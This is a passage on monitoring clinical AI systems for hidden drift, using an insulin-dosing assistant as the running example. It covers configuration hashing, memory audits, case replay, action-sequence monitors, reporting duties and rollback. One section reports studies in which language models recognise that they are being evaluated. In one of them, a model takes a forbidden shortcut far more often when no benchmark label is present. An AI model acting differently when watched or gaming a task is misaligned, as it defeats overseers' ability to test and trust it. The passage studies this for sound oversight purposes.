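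- *Changes for part of the day or part of the traffic.* A vendor could switch to a smaller model at busy times, which a test at 2 a.m. would miss. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault made answers wrong 10 percentage points more often, the overall score would fall by 1.6 points, which could pass for a bad night.

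The maker can reduce these gaps by testing at random times, adding long conversations and loading copies of real memories. Each addition takes money and clinicians' time. One public project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A device company can afford that, but not a nightly panel of specialists. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to trigger more thorough ones. At the rate of change they observed, the maker would investigate about one alarm a year for each endpoint, on top of its scheduled tests.

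Researchers have paid little attention to slow changes in systems that take several steps. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) took 262 papers on validating such systems and sorted them by main concern, with 105 on behaviour and 14 on whether validation results still hold over time. They argue for testing complete sequences of steps in realistic conditions, because parts that work correctly on their own can still form a faulty system.

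### A signed record of the configuration

An observer with access to the configuration can check it for changes directly instead of inferring them from the system's answers. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file, and almost any alteration to the file produces a different hash. The program lists the hashes in a record and signs it with a secret key, so that others can verify who issued the record and that nobody has altered it. If each record also contains the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove or rewrite an old entry without being detected.

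For the insulin assistant, two weekly records might look like this. The fingerprints are hypothetical, and real ones are much longer.

| Component | Entry | March 1 | March 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Version name from the vendor | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Prompts | Fingerprint | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Tools | Fingerprint | 51c0 | e77b |
| Permissions | List | Read record; write to own field | Read record; write to own field |
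| Hospital's insulin protocol | Fingerprint | b204 | b204 |
| Memory | Fingerprint and number of notes | 3c18; 1,900 | d95e; 2,350 |

The comparison immediately shows that the tools have changed, even if no patient has yet received a different dose. It does not show whether the new tool matters, so the maker still has to test it. A signature cannot guarantee that the record is complete or true. If the program takes its fingerprint from one copy of the prompts while the assistant uses another, the record will be wrong even though its signature is valid. It is safer to make the record from the files the running assistant has loaded, and to store it with each suggestion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in audit trails among the failures of such systems, because they prevent investigators from working out what happened.

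The first row is the weakest if the model runs on the vendor's computers. A version name is only the vendor's statement, and a familiar name can lead to a different model, as happened with the redirected Mistral model. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Another needs less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. Until a vendor offers such proofs, the maker can put the latest result of an identity test next to the version name.

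### Comparing memory over time

The last row of the record changes every day, so a new fingerprint there means nothing. The maker has to compare the contents. It could keep a weekly copy of the assistant's memory and count what is in it:

| | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes per patient | 3 | 11 |
| Notes about clinicians | 0 | 34 |
| Notes older than 14 days | 0% | 38% |
| Notes based only on the assistant's own earlier notes | 2% | 21% |

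An increase in notes per patient is expected. Notes about clinicians would break the content limit suggested earlier for a change control plan, and old notes would break the expiry limit, so a single count is enough to detect either problem without a statistical test. The last row is a warning that the assistant is relying more on its own guesses. The maker can count such notes only if the assistant records the source of each note.

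The copies also make it possible to search for information that is in the wrong place. Syed and colleagues describe one such failure, in which a system recalls an earlier user's health data in a new session. In the hospital, a program could check whether the notes supplied for one patient ever contain another patient's name or number.

### Replaying past cases with and without notes

Counting shows what the assistant has stored but not how the notes affect its advice. To measure that, the maker can replay past cases, giving the assistant the same glucose readings, meals and tool results it received at the time and changing only the memory.

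Suppose the maker takes 200 past cases and runs each one five times with an empty memory, five times with a copy of the memory from March, and five times with a copy from June. It then repeats these runs with the model that the regulator authorized, if that model is still available. The table gives the average suggested dose in units.

| | Empty memory | Memory from March | Memory from June |
|---|---|---|---|
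| Authorized model | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Current model | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

A nightly test with an empty memory compares only doses of 20.0 and 20.1 units, so it finds almost no difference. The June notes lower the dose by 0.3 units with the authorized model but by a full unit with the current one. The current model apparently gives the notes more weight. Testing the current model and the notes separately would have missed this effect.

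The maker must also find out which patients account for the difference. An average fall of one unit might mean that 150 patients get the same dose as before and 50 get four units less. If those 50 are the patients of doctors who often reject large doses, the maker can delete the notes about doctors and replay the cases. If the dose then returns to about 20 units, those notes were the cause.

Repeated runs matter because the model's answers vary. If the dose for one case has a standard deviation of two units between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 units for a single patient, but 0.09 units when averaged over all 200 patients. The replay can therefore measure the average effect well, but a one-unit difference for an individual patient may be noise.

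A replay shows that the notes lower the dose, but specialists have to judge whether the lower dose is better. A replay also covers only one decision at a time. If the assistant had suggested 20 units instead of 16 on Monday, the patient's glucose on Tuesday would have been different, so the old records cannot show what the assistant would have done next.

### Watching for new sequences of actions

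For an assistant that uses tools, the log of its actions is another way to detect changes. Normally, the assistant might read the glucose values, read the meals, calculate a dose and write a suggestion. If it starts to read its own notes, calculate a dose and write the suggestion without checking the glucose values, the change is visible only in the sequence of steps, because each action is permitted and the dose may look ordinary.

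A simple monitor divides the log into overlapping sequences of, say, three actions and raises an alarm at any it has not seen before. Some new sequences will appear by chance, and a formula known as the Good–Turing estimate predicts how many:

*chance that the next sequence is new ≈ sequences seen exactly once ÷ all sequences observed*.

Suppose a reference period contains 10,000 sequences, 12 of which occurred exactly once. The chance that the next sequence is new is then 0.12%. At 500 sequences a day, the hospital should expect about 0.6 new ones a day. If the sequences were independent, five or more new ones in a day would happen by chance about once in 2,500 days, so such a day deserves investigation.

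New sequences often have harmless causes, such as a new ward with a different routine, but the hospital should add them to the reference list only after someone has reviewed them. If the monitor adds them automatically, a dangerous sequence raises one alarm and then counts as normal. Errors within a familiar sequence are harder to catch, because an assistant can follow the usual steps and still give the wrong dose or write to the wrong patient's record. The monitor therefore also needs to check details, such as whether the patient number stays the same from the first step to the last.

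A second language model can review the log instead, including any reasoning that the first model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, describes this as typical practice for AI agents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they fail.

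### Comparing the model's internal activations

When a neural network processes a case, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The tests on medical images described earlier used activations from a late layer as features. On mammograms, those tests caught most changes in the mix of scanners, which a test on outputs usually missed. However, they compared patients while keeping the network fixed.

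To look for a change in the network itself, the maker does the opposite and runs the same cases through the old and new versions. One measure of the difference in a layer is

*d = average ‖new activations − old activations‖ ÷ average ‖old activations‖*,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list of numbers, treated as a vector. Apart from small numerical fluctuations, *d* is zero if nothing up to that layer has changed. The measure can reveal a change that no answer on the test cases shows.

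A large *d* does not always mean that care has changed. Suppose an update doubles every activation in the last layer before the output and halves the weights that the output applies to them. Then *d* is 1, a change of 100%, but every output stays the same. The feature test in Badea and colleagues' X-ray experiment was misleading in the same way, raising alarms although no output had changed. Care can also change without any change in the activations, for example if the maker lowers the score at which a program alerts a doctor.

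In language models, researchers also try to read particular concepts from activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations examined transcripts of behavioural tests. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, and three other recent Claude models did so in 32% to 36%. Such readings can reveal something the model never writes down, but they depend on the tools and the judge interpreting the activations correctly.

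This work requires access to the model's weights, so a maker that uses a hosted model has to leave it to the vendor. For the insulin assistant, replaying cases is also a more direct practical test, because it measures doses.

### When a model may recognize the test

Every method that uses test cases assumes that the system treats them like real ones. A program that maps an X-ray to a score cannot detect that it is being tested, but a general-purpose language model may detect that a case looks artificial and could then behave differently.

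Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, noted that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all speculated in writing during evaluations that they were being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on its pre-release tests of new models. In one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

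The 96% comes from one test of one model, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. The figure may also depend on the scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from a different set of tests, an earlier model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. It did so most often in situations such as resisting a shutdown or discovering unethical conduct. A routine question about insulin looks less like a test, so it might prompt this less often.

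*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated how often it cheats without the line almost fivefold. The work was done in a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

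It is still unclear how much awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour more generally. cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect. AISI tested two earlier Claude models for sabotage of safety research and found no spontaneous attempts, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

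None of these figures comes from a clinical system, and they may not apply to one. The insulin assistant has narrower tasks and little opportunity to cheat. Still, it might easily recognize its nightly test, because the 300 cases are always the same, a patient is called "Test 07" and no nurse ever replies. If the test account keeps a memory, the assistant might also store a note that these cases return every night.

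The maker can measure the effect in its own device by running matched cases in two forms, one openly marked as a test and one made to look like ordinary hospital work. A program outside the model would keep the outputs out of real patients' records. Suppose the assistant leaves out a necessary warning in 1% of the marked cases and 5% of the disguised ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 280 cases of each form. If the maker finds no difference, the assistant may still have recognized both forms as tests, so the maker still needs to check a random sample of real cases.

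## Who monitors, who is told and who can stop a system

The maker of the insulin assistant can write its own test cases, but only hospitals can supply a random sample of real cases. Often one organization has the evidence that a device has changed, and another has the power to act on it.

### Who knows what

The vendor knows when it changes the foundation model. The maker holds the change control plan, the test cases and the results for each version. The hospital records what happens to patients and knows its own documents, its settings and how its staff use the device. The regulator has read the plan, but after authorization it relies mainly on reports and inspections.

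Suppose the vendor's revised model gives stored notes more weight, which lowers the assistant's average suggested insulin dose by one unit. The vendor knows about the revision but not that a hospital uses the model to dose insulin. The maker's nightly test misses the change because it runs with no stored notes. The hospital sees slightly higher glucose readings and may blame sicker patients. Nobody tells the regulator, because no one has been seriously harmed. A notice from the vendor or a copy of the hospital's stored notes would have given the maker a reason to look further.

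The table shows who could notice each kind of hidden shift first, and whether that party must tell anyone.

| Hidden shift | Who could notice first | Duty in the US | Duty in the EU | Duty in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the foundation model | Vendor | Only by contract | Keep documentation for device makers up to date | Only by contract |
| A new treatment, laboratory test or local document changes results | Hospital | Only after a death or serious injury | Varies by country; AI Act duty due in August 2028 | No general duty in device law |
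| Clinicians check less | Hospital | As above | As above | As above |
| Stored notes change the advice | Maker, if it can read them; otherwise the hospital | Maker reports serious harm and dangerous malfunctions | Maker also reports significant trends | Maker also reports significant trends |

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the deadlines as 30 days, or five if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report malfunctions. A hospital that discovers that a new drug has made a risk score far too high therefore has no duty to tell anyone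 unless it links the score to a death or serious injury. FDA's quality rules expect manufacturers to get suppliers to agree, where applicable, to give notice of changes, but the rules do not bind the suppliers themselves.

The EU requires more. Manufacturers must report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones, so a gradual decline in a device's performance can become reportable before it seriously harms anyone. The AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to keep documentation current for companies that build on them, but this does not guarantee that those companies will be warned before each change. From August 2, 2028, hospitals would also have to monitor high-risk devices. If they had reason to think a device presented a risk, they would have to suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. The proposed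 revision of device law could remove this duty before it takes effect.

Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules for manufacturers in June 2025. Hospitals' duties come mainly from NHS safety standards, which put more responsibility on the organization using a system than device law does. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought this left it unclear who has to keep a service running when an AI system fails.

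### What adverse-event reports record

FDA publishes reports of harm and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but according to their breakdown by product type, no four devices could account for more than 82%. Either way, the database contains little or nothing about most AI devices.

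A product may have many reports because it has many users or a conscientious maker, and the database does not record how often people use each device. A product with few reports may still have serious problems. One platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

Many reports also lack basic facts, more often for AI devices than for devices in general.

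| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The form offers three types of event, and the 943 reports comprised 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Neither death report gave any reason to blame the device. In one injury report, a heart analysis had missed a patient's disease, but the maker traced the error to a human analyst.

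More complete forms would still miss most kinds of shift, because each form describes one event. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single case proves this, because one in five patients with a true risk of 80% would be healthy. Covariate shift and concept shift also appear only across many patients, and makers cannot report them in MAUDE. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant updates to training data and substantial changes in the conditions of use.

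*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. For 22 of the 43, the study found no report in MAUDE and no field safety notice (a manufacturer's notice to users about a corrective action) from any of 18 European countries. Manufacturers may have found many of these faults themselves, which is how monitoring should work, but anyone following the public reports would have had no warning. For the other 21, some reports may have come after the recall. The most common problem among recalled devices was the way people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected outputs (10).

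The review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from such data, and the review found no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs. It also cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received new software versions. An investigator interpreting a report on one of those devices needs to know which version was running.

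### How many hospitals check their AI

Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring models after introducing them, according to a national survey analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and another 18% did not know whether they did so at all. About half of the hospitals invited responded, and the survey covered billing and scheduling tools as well as clinical ones. The figures also do not show how thorough the monitoring was, which could range from a monthly control chart to an occasional look at a few cases.

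Surveys find lower rates of testing when they ask stricter questions. Healthcare Dive reported a study in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to do both. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* described a survey of 25 health system executives in which 92% of organizations evaluated other companies' AI tools before using them, but some ran formal test cases while others ran only limited pilots.

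Small hospitals have less to spend on such work. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders, small hospitals allocated a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems (Advisory Board, 2025). According to a press release on what seems to be the same survey, Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, six in ten AI contracts require no formal revalidation after a significant model update. The evidence is weak because the release does not show how the survey counted contracts, but it concerns the case in which a hospital depends most on the vendor and the maker.

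Among the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey that used predictive AI, half had developed some of it themselves. Such a hospital has both the test results and the patients' outcomes, so it avoids part of the information problem, but no outside maker checks its work. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use, separate from the rules for commercial devices.

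### What respondents told FDA in 2025

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. MedTech Dive counted more than 100 comments.

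Device companies opposed new general monitoring requirements. AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing quality rules already provide for monitoring and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models might not need any monitoring after release. But a locked model can become less accurate when patients and treatments change, as happened to the risk model that became miscalibrated as statins spread.

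Hospitals and surgeons wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argued that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a "black box", and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to try. It asked for standards requiring vendors to measure performance, set thresholds for further evaluation and keep users informed. It also asked that FDA's report form cover unstable algorithms and differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves.

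The hospitals' argument is strong for changes inside the device, which the maker is better placed to examine. It is weaker for changes in outcomes, because the maker cannot calculate an error rate without the hospital's labels. A workable way to divide the work would be for each hospital to supply outcomes and a record of local changes, and for the maker to analyse them and report back to every hospital.

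Patients asked for things that neither group measures. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights nonprofit, wrote that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Another patient, the AI strategist Dan Noyes, wanted makers to disclose when they update a model.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

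In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. According to Innolitics, the paper describes three forms of monitoring:

- running the approval tests again at intervals and comparing the results with the original thresholds;
- having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs;
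- watching for drift.

FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

Innolitics, which proposed such a trade to FDA in 2024, argues that a study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues as long as the device is in use. Innolitics is paid to help companies bring devices to market, so it would benefit from a cheaper route. The American Hospital Association suggested a related trade, in which makers with detailed monitoring plans should be able to add uses for a device with fewer 510(k) submissions.

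Lenz said new legal powers may be needed, but has also found FDA reluctant to use an option it already had. An earlier FDA guidance document allowed data gathered after approval to settle some questions about effectiveness.

Patients are also exposed to errors while the evidence comes in. Suppose FDA authorizes a device believing that 1% of its outputs contain serious errors, but the true rate is 2%. Fifty hospitals each use it for 100 outputs a day, and clinicians take four weeks to review a sample of 800. By then the device has produced 140,000 outputs, with 1,400 more serious errors than FDA expected, and the review would still miss the problem about a quarter of the time. Running the device on real patients before approval, without showing its outputs to the clinicians treating them, would require as many reviews but expose no patients to the errors. If the maker instead released the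 device at one hospital for the first four weeks, there would be 28 extra errors. Gathering evidence after approval is therefore much easier to defend with a staged release, though results from one hospital may not hold at the others.

Someone also has to check that monitoring happens. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes focusing inspections after release on devices whose outputs give objective reasons for concern. Coleman cites Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, who has said that the agency cannot by itself oversee AI after release. If the FDA relies on hospitals for help, devices at small hospitals will get the least scrutiny, because those hospitals have the fewest staff for the work.

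### From an alarm to an action

An alarm protects patients only if someone has decided in advance what to do about it. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted makers to define their monitoring signals before release, and thought a plan could link them to thresholds that stop further updates or start a planned one. They did not settle whether crossing a threshold could start an update without a new submission. For the insulin assistant, the rules might look like this:

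| Finding | Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| A test suggests that the foundation model has changed | Pause planned updates and rerun the approval tests | Maker |
| Doctors catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Let the assistant suggest doses but not place orders | Hospital or maker |
| Errors found by reviewers exceed the chart's limit | Return to the last version that passed | Maker |
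| The assistant has probably caused serious harm | Switch it off and report the harm | Hospital at its own site; maker or regulator everywhere |

Pausing updates keeps the system unchanged while the maker investigates, but it also blocks any update that would fix the fault. The maker may not be able to use its plan for an improvised repair, because the delegates noted that plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures. Narrowing the assistant's permissions is quicker and lets doctors keep getting its suggestions, but it works only if they check those suggestions more carefully than they checked the orders.

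The hospital can usually act fastest. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts without waiting for the maker or the FDA, but no US rule would have required it to warn other hospitals with the same program. A regulator can order a dangerous device off the market everywhere, but it usually learns of a problem after the hospital and the maker do.

### Why going back can be hard

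The earlier version may no longer work. The vendor may have retired the model it ran on, or the hospital may have changed since then. If the hospital with the intensive-care model had gone back to the version from before it switched to MetaVision, the old fault would have returned.

Memory makes it even harder to return cleanly to an earlier version. If the assistant's newer version has written notes for four weeks, the maker has three options. It can let the earlier version read them, which carries over any errors and creates a combination that nobody has tested. It can restore a copy of the memory from four weeks ago, which would lose anything noted since, such as a patient's severe low. Or it can clear the memory, which loses even more. The choice is easier if every note records its source and the version that wrote it, because the maker can then delete the assistant's own conclusions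 and keep what nurses confirmed. Even then, the maker cannot retract a wrong entry that staff have already copied from the record into a discharge letter.

Staffing may have changed as well. Suppose the assistant places 500 insulin orders a day. If doctors had to approve each one, at 30 seconds an order, they would need about four extra hours a day in total. If the assistant were switched off and doctors worked out and entered every dose themselves, at three minutes each, they would need 25 hours. A hospital that has given those hours to other work cannot get them back immediately, and some doctors may be out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. The delegates also noted that health services often depend on electronic systems, which makes it harder to return to older ways of working. A hospital can test how prepared it is for a failure by running one ward without the assistant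 for a day.
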